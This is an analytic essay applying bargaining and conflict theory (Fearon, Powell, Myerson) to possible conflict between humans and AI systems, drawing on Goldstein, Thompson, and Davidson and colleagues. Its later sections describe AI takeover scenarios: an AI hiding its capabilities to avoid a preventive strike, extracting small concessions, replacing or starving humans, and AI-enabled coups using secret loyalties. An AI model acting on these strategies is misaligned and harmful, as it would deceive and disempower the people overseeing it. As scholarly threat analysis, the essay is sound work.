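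After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal, and no coalition formed against it. Waltz expected one to form in time. Wohlforth replied in 1999 that the American lead was too large to match. He added that because the United States lies across an ocean from the other great powers, a state that armed itself to counter Washington would first frighten its own neighbours. Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats rather than strength alone, and that few of them expected an American invasion. John Ikenberry's explanation was that the United States had restrained itself through alliances and institutions. Robert Pape thought "soft" balancing had begun, such as the diplomatic resistance to the Iraq war of 2003, but Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks answered that those governments had ordinary reasons for what they did.

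The United States accounted for about two fifths of the world's military spending in the 2000s and a smaller share of its economy, so the other states combined were not outmatched. But many of the richest were its allies, and the rest distrusted one another. Whether the United States was the preponderant agent therefore depended on which coalition one thought possible. The absence of a coalition against it also fits opposite explanations. If Walt or Ikenberry was right, American restraint may have kept one from forming, in which case the mere possibility of a coalition constrained the United States, but if Wohlforth was right, the other states had judged resistance hopeless. China's later military growth has not settled the dispute, because it is mostly one state arming itself rather than a coalition.

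### What a far more capable opponent adds

In all these cases, the strong member was a person or a state run by people, and could plan and persuade about as well as its opponents. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that the first states may have arisen when control of weapons, information and food came to decide conflicts more than the size of a coalition did. Differences in individual strength would then have widened and the square law would have stopped holding, making equality unstable.

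Better information helps even an agent that is no stronger. If a rising against a bully needs seven of ten villagers, the bully can prevent it by keeping four at home. A bully who knows which four are the most frightened can ignore the others. The villagers, meanwhile, have to guess one another's intentions.

The bully can bribe the villagers at very little cost. Suppose he promises each villager 2.1 for staying at home if that decides the outcome, and 0.1 for staying at home otherwise. When exactly six others join, a villager gets 2 by joining and 2.1 by staying. In every other case, staying was already better without the bribe. So all ten stay at home, and because no single villager's choice decided the outcome, the bully pays each of them only 0.1. He spends 1 in total to prevent an uprising worth 30 to the village. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó described this trick in 2007 as a way to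 bribe voters. It works only if the villagers believe the promise and can't make a binding agreement to refuse.

Deceiving them takes even fewer resources. In the two-group model, B submits if it is less than one-third sure that A will resist, so a forged message suggesting that A has made a deal may be enough. Qin's ministers were good at such deception. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, the minister Zhang Yi persuaded the king of Chu to break his alliance with Qi in 313 BC by promising him 600 *li* of land. Once the alliance had ended, Zhang Yi said that he had promised only six. The king attacked Qin in a rage and lost. An agent that could hold a different, well-informed conversation with every member at once could try to deceive them all, although members who publicly compared what it had told them might discover the deception and gain a shared grievance.

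Speed matters because a coalition has its full strength only once it has assembled. Under the square law, ten people attacking together have a strength of 100 and beat the opponent of skill 50. But if the opponent strikes while they are still gathering, and meets them in groups of three, three and four, it beats them all, because the groups' strengths add up to only 9 + 9 + 16 = 34. A rule agreed beforehand saves the group time, because its members need only recognise a breach, without debating how to respond. But they can write such a rule only for wrongs they have thought of. If an agent keeps finding new ways to take from them, they would first have to agree that it had done anything wrong.

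## Bargaining under the threat of force

A group that could fight a strong member rarely has to. If both sides can roughly predict how a fight would end, they can agree on terms that reflect the likely result and avoid the harm of fighting. The threat of force then shapes the terms, and it protects the weaker side only as far as those terms do.

### Why some deal is better than fighting

Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys lives and property, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division the war ends in. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what kept the two sides from making a deal, not just that one side had much to gain from the war.

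Suppose two sides are dividing something worth 1 in total. If they fight, side 1 wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything, but fighting costs the two sides *c*₁ and *c*₂. Side 1 then expects *p* − *c*₁ from a war and side 2 expects 1 − *p* − *c*₂. Both prefer a peaceful deal that gives side 1 a share *x* whenever

*p* − *c*₁ < *x* < *p* + *c*₂.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. With even odds and costs of 0.1 for each side, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. The range exists whenever the costs are greater than zero.

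A side's *c* is its cost of war divided by the value of the prize. If war costs a side 10, its *c* is 0.1 when the prize is worth 100, but only 0.01 when the prize is worth 1,000. A larger prize therefore narrows the range.

Fearon assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. He thought that few disputes were truly indivisible, since opponents can pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that indivisibility never explains a war by itself. If two princes want the same throne and one has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for it, both would prefer a lottery that gives him the same chance without any deaths. But nothing forces the loser of the lottery to accept the result.

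### What strength does to the terms

If the stronger side would win 95 per cent of the time, and fighting would still do each side 0.1 worth of damage, the stronger side will not accept less than 0.85, so the weaker side gets at most 0.15. If the stronger side can make a final offer, the weaker side gets nothing, because its expected result from war (0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05) is worse than giving up everything.

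The most the weaker side can hope for is 1 − *p* + *c*₁, its own chance of winning plus the losses it can inflict on its opponent. As *p* approaches 1, this maximum approaches *c*₁. A side with no chance of winning may still keep something if it can inflict heavy losses, but an opponent that could win without losses has no reason to leave it anything.

When a strong agent faces a group, *p* depends on how many opponents bargain together. In the earlier contest between an agent of strength 5 and ten agents of strength 1, with *α* at 2, the strong agent beats any one of the ten 96 per cent of the time and all ten together 20 per cent of the time. If fighting loses each side 0.1, whoever wins, the strong agent can insist on at least 0.86 in a dispute with one of them but can get no more than 0.3 in a dispute with all ten. It therefore has good reason to deal with them separately.

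### Bluffing and hidden strength

Two sides can fail to reach a deal if each knows something about its own strength or determination that the other does not. Suppose each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, and would lose the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. Each will then refuse any share below 60 per cent, and no division can give both that much. They could compare what they know, but each would get better terms by seeming stronger than it is, so neither can rely on what the other says.

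Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

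Fighting a war it can't win can also be worthwhile for a group whose opponent doesn't know how determined it is. Fearon suggests that small peoples such as the Finns and the Chechens have fought much larger powers partly to show how hard they are to subdue. In terms of the bargaining range, they were trying to convince their opponents that *c*₁ was larger than they had thought.

However, learning what an adversary wants does not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while it was unsure what he wanted, and resolved to fight as it became more confident that he wanted more than it could accept. If ignorance had been the only obstacle to a deal, the risk of war should have fallen as Britain learned more.

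### Parity, preponderance and the risk of war

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether equal or unequal power between states keeps the peace. Some hold that a balance of power restrains every state. Others argue that when one state is clearly stronger, the weaker state would be foolish to fight and the stronger one has no need to.

Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, argues that both schools overlook part of the bargaining. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but its opponent also demands more. To find out which effect is larger, Powell modelled two states that take turns proposing how to divide a territory. Each can accept the other's proposal, make a counter-offer or attack. Both know the odds of victory, but neither knows how costly the other would find a war.

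If each state knew the other's costs, there would be no war. The state that preferred the existing division would concede just enough that the other would gain nothing by fighting. A state that has to guess may offer too little, because it keeps more if the other accepts a smaller offer.

Let *q* be the share of the territory that side 1 already holds. If each state thinks that the other's cost could be anything from zero to the value of the whole territory, with all values equally likely, the probability of war is

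|*p* − *q*| − |*p* − *q*|²

until the gap between *p* and *q* reaches one half, after which it stays at 25 per cent. The table gives the risk for a few cases.

| Share that side 1 holds | Side 1 would win 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0% | 16% | 24% |
| **70%** | 16% | 0% | 16% |
| **90%** | 24% | 16% | 0% |

War is least likely when the division of benefits matches the division of power. Equal power therefore keeps the peace between two states with equal shares, but it is dangerous when one of them holds 90 per cent of the territory, because the other has much to gain by fighting. If neither state likes to gamble, the risk of war is zero when the two divisions match, whatever the states believe about each other's costs of fighting. When the divisions differ, the exact risk depends on those beliefs.

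Other models give different results. In one by Fearon, which Powell describes, a state seizes something and its opponent must accept the loss or fight, and the distribution of power makes no difference to the risk of war. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman, where domestic politics fixes each state's demands, unequal power makes war less likely.

The historical statistical studies that Powell reviewed were just as divided. Siverson and Tennefoss found that equality was safer, while Kim and Moul each found that preponderance was. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that equality went with peace in the nineteenth century and with war in the twentieth. Mansfield found the least war when power was either very equal or very unequal, and two further studies found no relationship at all. Powell argues that the results conflict because these studies compared states' strength without accounting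 for what each state already held. If he is right, results should vary with how closely states' power matched their possessions in the period studied. His explanation was hard to test because nobody had a good measure of how satisfied each state was with its share.

Later research has not settled the question. In *Gravitating toward War* (2008), Håvard Hegre found that inequality may make a pair of states more peaceful, but that powerful states are more likely to fight in general. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the conditions Fearon identified are necessary for war but not sufficient. When those conditions hold, chance partly determines whether a dispute ends in war, so even a correct theory would predict individual wars poorly.

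Peace between unequal sides is therefore little evidence of how well the weaker side is doing. In the bottom right corner of the table, the risk of war is zero because side 2 has only a 10 per cent chance of winning and already holds only 10 per cent of the territory. If the territory were evenly divided and side 1 became strong enough to win 95 per cent of the time, a side 2 with average costs of fighting would offer 70 per cent of the territory to side 1 and still face a one in four risk of attack.

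### Why a growing power cannot buy peace with promises

So far we have assumed that the odds of victory are fixed. If one side is becoming stronger, war can break out even though both sides know everything about each other and would prefer a deal.

Suppose two sides divide 100 in each of two periods. A war in the first period destroys 10 of the 100 in each period, and the winner takes the rest. The declining side has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 10 per cent chance in the second.

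| | Declining side's total | Rising side's total |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 144 | 36 |
| A 75–25 split in both periods | 150 | 50 |
| The most the rising side can credibly offer | 119 | 81 |

The declining side expects 144 from war because it has an 80 per cent chance of winning 90 today and 90 tomorrow. Both sides would do better by splitting the 100 available each day 75–25. But by tomorrow the rising side could expect 81 from fighting (90 per cent of 90), so any promise it makes now to accept 25 then is not credible. Even if it gives up all 100 today, it can credibly promise its opponent only 19 tomorrow. The declining side therefore attacks, because peace would give it at most 119.

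Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would like the rising one to guarantee its future restraint, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once that state was dominant. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

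A smaller shift need not cause a war. If the declining side's chance of winning fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the rising side could expect only 45 from fighting tomorrow. It could then credibly offer up to 155 over the two periods, more than the 144 the declining side expects from war.

Powell derives the general condition for a shift that happens once and lasts for good. If *Δ* is the rise in the growing side's chance of winning and *d* is the share of the prize that war destroys, then patient sides are certain to fight when

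*Δ*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys three tenths, the shift has to be about 43 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift is large enough.

Patience made retaliation more effective in repeated dealings, but here it makes a declining side readier to fight now, because a patient side gives more weight to the long run of bad bargains ahead. The declining side also cannot count on retaliating later, when it will be too weak.

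The same mechanism operates when attacking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot each other in the back. Repeated meetings do not help them because the first may be fatal, as in Hobbes's natural condition. Suppose either of two equal sides would win 65 per cent of the time by striking first, and each loses the equivalent of 10 per cent of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 55 per cent of the prize to refrain from attacking, so no division can satisfy both. In Powell's terms, a side that waits gives the advantage to the other, which amounts to a sudden shift in power.

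Keeping the peace can also become too expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. A state with an income of 100 a year that has to spend 15 to deter a rival keeps 85. If a war had a 95 per cent chance of removing the rival but permanently cost the state a tenth of its income, its expected income from fighting would be 85.5, counting defeat as zero, so it would do slightly better to fight.

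### What can prevent a preventive war

A rising side that foresees an attack has a reason to limit its own growth. Fearon gives the example of European states that gained territory and then let their rivals gain some too, which diplomats called compensation. This is easier with land than with skill or knowledge, as is also true of transfers of power between allies.

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that the most dangerous shifts in power usually come from a decision to arm, for example by building nuclear weapons. A state has no reason to start such a programme if others can see it and would attack to stop it. They conclude that preventive wars come from programmes that other states suspect but cannot observe clearly.

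Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia had reason to promise restraint there, but no one could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin more willing to risk war, though he does not think it was the only cause of the First World War.

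Many shifts in power have passed without a war between the rising and declining states. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) examines twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and argues that the declining state's military strategy determines whether a shift leads to war. A declining state that plans a war of manoeuvre is likely to attack, while one that plans a war of attrition, in which each side wears the other down, lets the shift happen. This agrees with Powell's condition if a war of manoeuvre promises a quick victory with few losses, and so a small *d*. Twelve cases are too few to rule out other explanations.

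With more than two states, the danger point also depends on coalitions. In Niou and Ordeshook's model of preventive war, if one state holds 45 per cent of all resources and is growing faster than the rest, the others have to stop it before it passes half. But each must also worry about which ally would gain most from the victory, so they may not act in time.

### Slow shifts and small concessions

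Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow shifts in power can cause preventive war if they persist, even though no single step changes the odds by much, and that the war may come only after some delay.

Suppose the declining side's chance of winning starts at 80 per cent and falls by 5 points every period. War destroys a tenth of the prize, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.95. By fighting now, the declining side can get an average of 72 out of 100 per period. The rising side could wait four periods, until its own chance had risen from 20 to 40 per cent, and then fight. After discounting, this would give it an average of 29.3 per period. It would accept a lasting peace only if it got at least that much, which leaves the declining side at most 70.7. The declining side therefore does better by attacking now, even though each 5-point fall is well below the 11-point threshold.

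The result changes when a side grows stronger only through what its opponent concedes. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) models two states bargaining over territory, where whoever holds more of it is more likely to win the next war. Fearon proved that the weaker side gives up land without fighting, as long as small transfers change the odds of winning only slightly. Each time, the stronger side demands the most that the weaker side would give up rather than fight.

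The outcome depends on how strongly land affects the odds of winning a war. Suppose the stronger side makes the offers and starts with 60 per cent of the land. If *α* is 2 in the contest success function from the coalition models, that side would win a war 69 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the discount factor is 0.9 and that war would cost the weaker side half of what the whole territory yields in one period. By Fearon's formula, the stronger side's share of the land grows by less than 1 percentage point in the first period, but it reaches 72 per cent after ten periods and 100 per cent in the nineteenth, without a battle. If *α* is one half instead, the stronger side would win only 55 per cent of the time at the start, and the 60–40 division lasts indefinitely.

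A weak side can therefore disappear through a series of concessions, each of them sensible when it is made. Even early on, fighting is no better for it than accepting the next small loss. It may fight, however, if a single concession would greatly worsen its odds in a war, as giving up a crucial mountain pass could. Powell calculates that if war destroys a share *d* of the prize, the shift in the odds must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make war certain between patient states. This is again 11 percentage points when *d* is a tenth. Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands in 1939, largely because its leaders believed that Stalin would use them to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

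### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. He counts any large and sustained violent conflict as a war, so these systems could fight one without having a government. The combatant could be a single system, many copies of one system or a loose movement within existing states. He argues that three causes of war would be unusually strong in such a conflict.

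One reason people and AIs might fail to reach a bargain is that they disagree about who would win a war. Tests of AI systems measure, for example, the share of exam questions answered correctly, and no one knows how to turn such a score into a chance of victory. There would be no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from, and no experience with many of the weapons. AI systems may also behave unexpectedly outside the settings in which people tested them. Goldstein recognises that the two sides could find a war hard to predict and still agree on the odds. He expects them to disagree because they may analyse evidence differently, people may refuse to believe that an AI could beat them, and each side would have a reason to bluff.

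The next cause is the growth of AI capabilities. Systems improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more data and computing power, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and systems that help build their successors could speed up the process. Humans would be the declining side and could not rely on a bargain made while the AI was weaker. Some of the most important bargains would themselves shift power, such as one that gives humans an off-switch or one that lets the AI improve itself.

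Finally, the two sides might not be able to keep a war limited. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, Goldstein points out that enemies often observe limits they never negotiated, such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Such a limit is a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. So a side does better by limiting the war only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will do the same.

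Many familiar limits in war hold because each side spares what it wants the other to spare. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory to protect, and biological weapons would not hurt them. Their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein concludes that a war could easily become total even if both sides wanted to avoid that.

### How strong the case for war is

Goldstein's argument about information is the easiest to resist. He assumes that both sides act rationally, but Fearon notes that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds. Disagreeing because they analyse the same evidence differently is a failure of rationality. Rational agents can still disagree if one side bluffs or conceals information, and a growing AI would have a motive to do both. If it expects humans to strike while they still can, it gains by looking weaker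 than it is. Successful concealment would prevent a preventive war, but only because humans would miss their chance to stop the AI.

Goldstein recommends better tests of AI capabilities and more research into how the systems work internally. This would reduce disagreement about the odds but would not make an AI's promises more credible. Humans could even learn from accurate tests that they have little time left to act. Britain's experience in the 1930s suggests that better information brings peace only if an acceptable deal exists.

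His argument about growth is stronger, but humans have more control over AI systems than a declining state usually has over its rival's economy. Humans build the chips, supply the electricity and decide how much to train each system, at least until AI systems can do these things without them. Humans could therefore stop the shift in power without a war, and Goldstein recommends capping the growth of capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving AI systems. But humans would have to act together, and a company or country that expects to gain from a more capable system has little reason to stop, even if humanity as a whole is losing power. States might threaten to sabotage one another's projects, but that would be bargaining between humans rather than between humans and AI systems.

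The claim that AI abilities appear suddenly is also less secure than it once seemed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the apparent jumps came from how researchers scored the tests, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides gradual progress. Goldstein cites Fearon's 1996 result to suggest that bargaining can reliably prevent war when power shifts smoothly. But that result covers power that one side gains through the other's concessions, not the power of an AI that keeps improving whatever anyone concedes. Krainin's finding suggests that steady growth can be enough to cause a war, so the danger remains even if AI abilities improve gradually.

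A war might also be too destructive to be worth starting. By Powell's condition, if war would destroy half of what patient sides are fighting over, no shift in power makes them certain to fight. Data centres in the middle of cities would make a war harder to limit, and so make people less willing to begin one. Goldstein proposes using trade to give both sides more to lose, for example by giving AI systems property and contract rights. The prospect of such losses deters only a side that would suffer them. An AI that could rebuild quickly, or that cared little about what the war destroyed, would have a small *c* however much humans suffered.

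The problem of focal points concerns how a war would spread more than whether it would start. An AI trained on human writing would know every convention people use to limit wars, and the two sides could also negotiate limits openly. But knowing a convention is of little use to a side that has nothing for its enemy to spare. Goldstein discusses two ideas that would create the missing symmetry. The first comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed that nuclear powers publish "price lists". Goldstein adapts this by matching each human city to a cluster of computers. The second is to give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica.

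An early attack also requires someone able to order it and willing to bear the losses. Goldstein treats humanity as one party, but in practice many governments would have to agree on the danger and on when to act, and each would rather have another take the risk. While they hesitated, an AI could ask for small concessions, none of them worth a war. Judging by Fearon's model of territory, this could go on until the humans had nothing left to concede. Humans may therefore be at least as likely to miss the right time to fight as to go to war.

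Goldstein deliberately leaves out AI that is dramatically stronger than humans. He observes that models of strategic conflict do not apply to people who step on anthills, because the cost of conflict shrinks as the gap in power grows. In Fearon's formula, the weaker side can get at most 1 − *p* + *c*₁ from a peaceful bargain, where *p* is the stronger side's chance of winning and *c*₁ is its cost of fighting. Ants have no chance of winning and impose almost no cost, so any peace leaves them with only what the person does not happen to want.

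## Dependence, exit and withheld output

An agent that no coalition could hurt may still hold back if it wants something from the others. They can stay away from it, take their work to someone else or stop producing what it would seize, all without fighting and sometimes without organising.

### Avoiding a bully

*Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) simulates twenty agents competing over a resource. In every round each agent visits one other, and host and visitor each choose to be aggressive or to yield. If only one is aggressive, it gets 1 and the other gets 0.4. If both yield, each gets 0.6. If both are aggressive, they fight, and the higher-ranked agent always wins and gets *f*, while the loser gets nothing.

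The number *f* measures how much higher-ranked agents gain from a fight. When *f* is 0, rank makes no difference, and when it is 1, a higher-ranked agent gains as much by fighting as it would if its opponent gave in. The agents repeat whatever has worked well for them and do not plan ahead. When *f* is low, they avoid fights by settling on a convention, either that hosts yield to visitors or that visitors yield to hosts.

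When *f* reaches 0.4, the top-ranked agent stops following the convention. An agent gets 0.4 for yielding to an aggressive opponent, so one that is sure to win does better by fighting once *f* exceeds 0.4. If the agents meet at random, more of them become bullies, aggressive both at home and away, as *f* rises. Near 0.7 the convention collapses, and the weaker half of the population always yields while the stronger half never does. In one comparison, 31 per cent of random meetings ended in a fight.

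If agents can choose whom to visit, most of them keep the convention however large *f* becomes. They learn to visit hosts that yield and avoid hosts that fight, so bullies lose their visitors. In the model, when *f* is 0.7, a bully that receives one visitor a round gets 1.7, with 1 from the host it visits and 0.7 from the fight at home. Without visitors it gets only 1, less than the 1.4 that an agent gets when it receives one visitor peacefully. Bullies make up at most about a fifth of the population, and they are rarer at *f* = 0.9 than at 0.7.

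This boycott has no second-order free riders (agents who leave the punishing to others), because each visitor gains by going elsewhere. It also works when agents change partners far more slowly than they change their behaviour. But it weakens the bully only if strength depends on income. In another version of the model, where rank depends on accumulated payoffs, bullies lose their visitors, then their income and then their rank. They then learn to yield, and recover. Over a long run, every agent spends about the same time at each rank.

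This protection is incomplete because agents can choose whom to visit but cannot turn a visitor away. A bully still takes its 1 from every host it visits, and loses only what it would have gained from others' visits. Foley and colleagues also assume that bullies cannot put general obstacles in anyone's way. A strong agent that can close the roads, or drive every alternative partner out of business, does not have to worry about being unpopular.

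### A superintelligence that wants what people produce

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks whether similar incentives could protect people from a superintelligence that gives no weight to their welfare. In his example, the superintelligence wants zinc to make paperclips, and people own the zinc. He then removes people's protections from the example one at a time.

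At first, people can still punish theft. The superintelligence buys its zinc if it expects that being punished for stealing would leave it worse off than paying. But people will punish a theft only if doing so would leave them better off than letting it pass, so they may tolerate small thefts.

Thompson then supposes that the superintelligence is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. People can move some of their production to a rival's territory. Let *S* be what the local superintelligence gets in one period by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later period once people have left, and *T* what it gets per period by taking little enough that they stay. (In the retaliation model, *T* stood for the payoff from cheating.) Restraint is at least as good as theft when

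*T*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*).

As with the retaliation threshold, this simplifies to

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The left side is the discounted loss from driving people away, and the right side is the immediate gain from taking everything.

With *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the superintelligence restrains itself if its discount factor is at least 4/8, or 0.5. If *s* is 5, the threshold rises to 4/5, or 0.8. At a discount factor of 0.7, restraint is worth 20 in total. Theft is worth 14.7 when *s* is 2, so the superintelligence spares people, but 21.7 when *s* is 5, so it robs them. If *s* is 6 or more, it robs them however patient it is.

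How far *s* falls depends on what people can take with them. A programmer can take most of what makes her productive, whereas a miner has to leave the mine behind. People also need somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes that the rival takes less, perhaps because it has little use for zinc or is more benevolent. If every superintelligence took as much as the first, or if they agreed to return anyone who fled, people would gain nothing by leaving.

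For people who have no exit, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 comparison of roving bandits with a bandit who settles down and rules. A roving bandit takes everything because someone else will rob the village next year. A settled bandit leaves people enough to keep working because he has an encompassing interest, a stake in their future output. The inequality stays the same, but *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason or means to produce more.

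The settled bandit may still take a great deal. Suppose people produce 100 units when untaxed and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. A ruler who wants the most revenue sets the tax at 50 per cent. Output falls to 50, and the ruler takes 25 and leaves 25. Thompson adds that a superintelligence might bind itself to a fixed tax so that people dare to produce more. He also accepts that his reasoning covers slavery. He expects a patient owner to feed, educate and heal its slaves where that raises their output, and to avoid torture where it lowers output. By the same reasoning, the owner would treat them cruelly where that raises output.

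Last, Thompson supposes that the superintelligence has no long-term stake in people. It has one chance to take from them and doesn't care what happens to them afterwards. But people need not produce a surplus for it to take. If they produce only enough to live on, robbing them is not worth the effort, and a superintelligence that wants more zinc has to pay in advance. Let *E* be the value to it of buying the zinc and *I* the value of ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. Since it pays now and receives the zinc later, it buys only if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*, where *β* is its discount factor over the wait. If buying is worth 4 and ignoring people is worth 3, *β* must be at least 0.75. Thompson takes this idea from Peter Leeson's work on how people traded with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

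This refusal needs no coalition, because anyone who expects to lose a surplus already has a reason not to produce one. Thompson says that people's welfare worsens at each step, but by his own ranking of payoffs they do better when the superintelligence buys on credit than when a patient monopolist taxes them, partly because he drops taxation from the last game. He also leaves forced labour out of that game. A superintelligence able to watch everyone could punish people for producing too little, which would make refusal dangerous.

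Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if sanctions, exit and patience all fail at once. He expects patience in particular to hold, because a digital agent with backups has no natural lifespan. But an agent that could live indefinitely may still be impatient. If a superintelligence expects a rival to replace it next year, it has little reason to protect next year's output. Similarly, Olson's roving bandits had no stake in any one village, even if they could expect to live to old age.

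### Gains from trade and the cost of staying alive

A superintelligence could presumably mine zinc better than people can, but Thompson thinks it would still want their zinc because of comparative advantage. An agent has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than others do by spending time on it. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the taxes herself would lose her $500 in earnings.

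The argument shows that both sides can gain from a trade, but not that Betty earns enough to live on. Alice would never pay her more than $500, and if a program could prepare the return for $2, Betty could charge at most $2. That might still be better for her than nothing, but it would not be enough to buy a meal.

The same ceiling applies to any work that people do for an AI system. Suppose a robot can do a person's daily work with 1 unit of energy, while that person's food and heating take 5. If the AI system is short of energy, it will give at most 1 unit for the day's work. Salib and Goldstein write that an AI in this position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

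They are more hopeful if computer chips are the scarce resource, because people do not need advanced chips to survive. Suppose running the robot for a day also ties up chips that could have earned 50 on another task. It would now cost the AI system 51 to do the job itself, so it might pay a person well over 5. Wages could rise as AI improves, since each hour of chip time becomes more valuable. The economist Noah Smith has made a similar case for well-paid human work in a world of superhuman AI.

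But someone can make more chips. As long as an hour of chip time is worth far more than it costs to provide, an AI system has a reason to build factories and power stations until the gap closes, and these use land and energy that people also need. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might remove the energy shortage as well, for example by building fusion reactors. People's wages depend on which shortage lasts longest, which is an empirical question. Comparative advantage could support wages for years and then stop, even if no one's intentions changed.

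### When the strong agent can replace people

Thompson's inequality protects people only if driving them off or ruining them reduces what the superintelligence gets later. In his model, the superintelligence can trade, take a little, take everything or, in the last game, ignore people, but it cannot clear people away and put machines on their land. Adding that option changes the effect of patience. The extension below is inferred from that model and is not a result in his paper.

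In this example, *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, as before. The superintelligence can now also take everything immediately, spend 30 on machines, and get 8 in every later period from the land and energy that people had been using. The table gives the total discounted value of each option.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Tax people | Replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 11.3 | **10** | −14.7 |
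| 0.8 | 18 | **30** | 12 |
| 0.95 | 48 | **120** | 132 |

In this example, a very impatient superintelligence robs people, a moderately patient one taxes them, and a very patient one replaces them with machines, because the extra 2 per period eventually repays the machines' cost. People are safe only if the discount factor is between 0.5 and about 0.93, or between 0.5 and 0.75 if the machines cost 10 instead of 30. Whenever machines would yield more than the tax, a sufficiently patient agent will buy them, so the agent's long life, which Thompson finds reassuring, is a reason for concern.

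A patient superintelligence still has reason to spare people if machines would yield it less than people pay in tax. This may well be true early on, since people already have the mines, skills and roads, and replacing them would require an industrial base that does not exist. But people also consume much of what they produce. A superintelligence that replaced them would keep that share too, so its machines could be less productive than people and still yield more than the tax.

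The threat to withhold output has the same weakness. Thompson is right that nobody can steal zinc that nobody has mined, but the ore, the fields and the sunlight that falls on them are still there if people refuse to work.

Thompson briefly considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people, and suggests that it would have little reason to steal. It might still harm them, for example through pollution, and he thinks they could then pay it to stop. He argues that the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they would also need to have something that the superintelligence wants and cannot take or make for itself, and a self-sufficient agent, by definition, wants few such things.

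### Rulers who need helpers

Rulers have always needed other people to fight, collect taxes and carry out orders. A subject who could never defeat the army has some protection if the ruler has to pay and persuade its soldiers.

*The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson, 2008) models a ruler who needs captains to help him beat a series of challengers. The captains fight only if they expect a reward afterwards, but a ruler who has just won is tempted to keep the money. If he could replace any captain without any loss to himself, he would have no reason to pay any of them, and the captains would foresee this and refuse to fight for him.

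If the ruler deals with each captain separately, a captain he cheats will leave, but the others won't find out. Myerson proves that such a ruler would be better off with a larger force than he can credibly promise to pay. He can solve this by gathering his captains in a court, where they talk to one another. If he then cheats one, all of them stop trusting him and he faces the next challenger alone. Giving his supporters this power to bring him down makes his promises believable and attracts more support.

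Suppose a country yields its ruler 100 a year, a challenger appears every five years on average, and the ruler discounts the future at 5 per cent a year. With his captains he has an even chance of winning each battle, and without them he is sure to lose. By Myerson's formula, this dependence makes him willing to pay the captains up to 40 a year in total. If we extend the formula to give the ruler machines that can fight, he will pay the captains at most 25 if the machines alone would win one battle in four, and nothing if they would win half the time.

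Myerson's ruler bargains with his captains, not with the population, and the captains may be content to share in the plunder. Ordinary people benefit only if some of the people the ruler needs have their own reasons to object. Dragu and Polborn describe one such reason, which is officials' fear of being punished after the ruler falls. Officials with this fear put less effort into illegal orders, so the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they carry out properly than with an illegal one that they sabotage by delay.

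Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could end this dependence. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company might use these systems to replace soldiers and officials who would have refused to join a coup. Someone might also build secret loyalties into systems that others believe to be neutral, or keep the most dangerous capabilities for a small group. They warn that such coups could happen even in established democracies.

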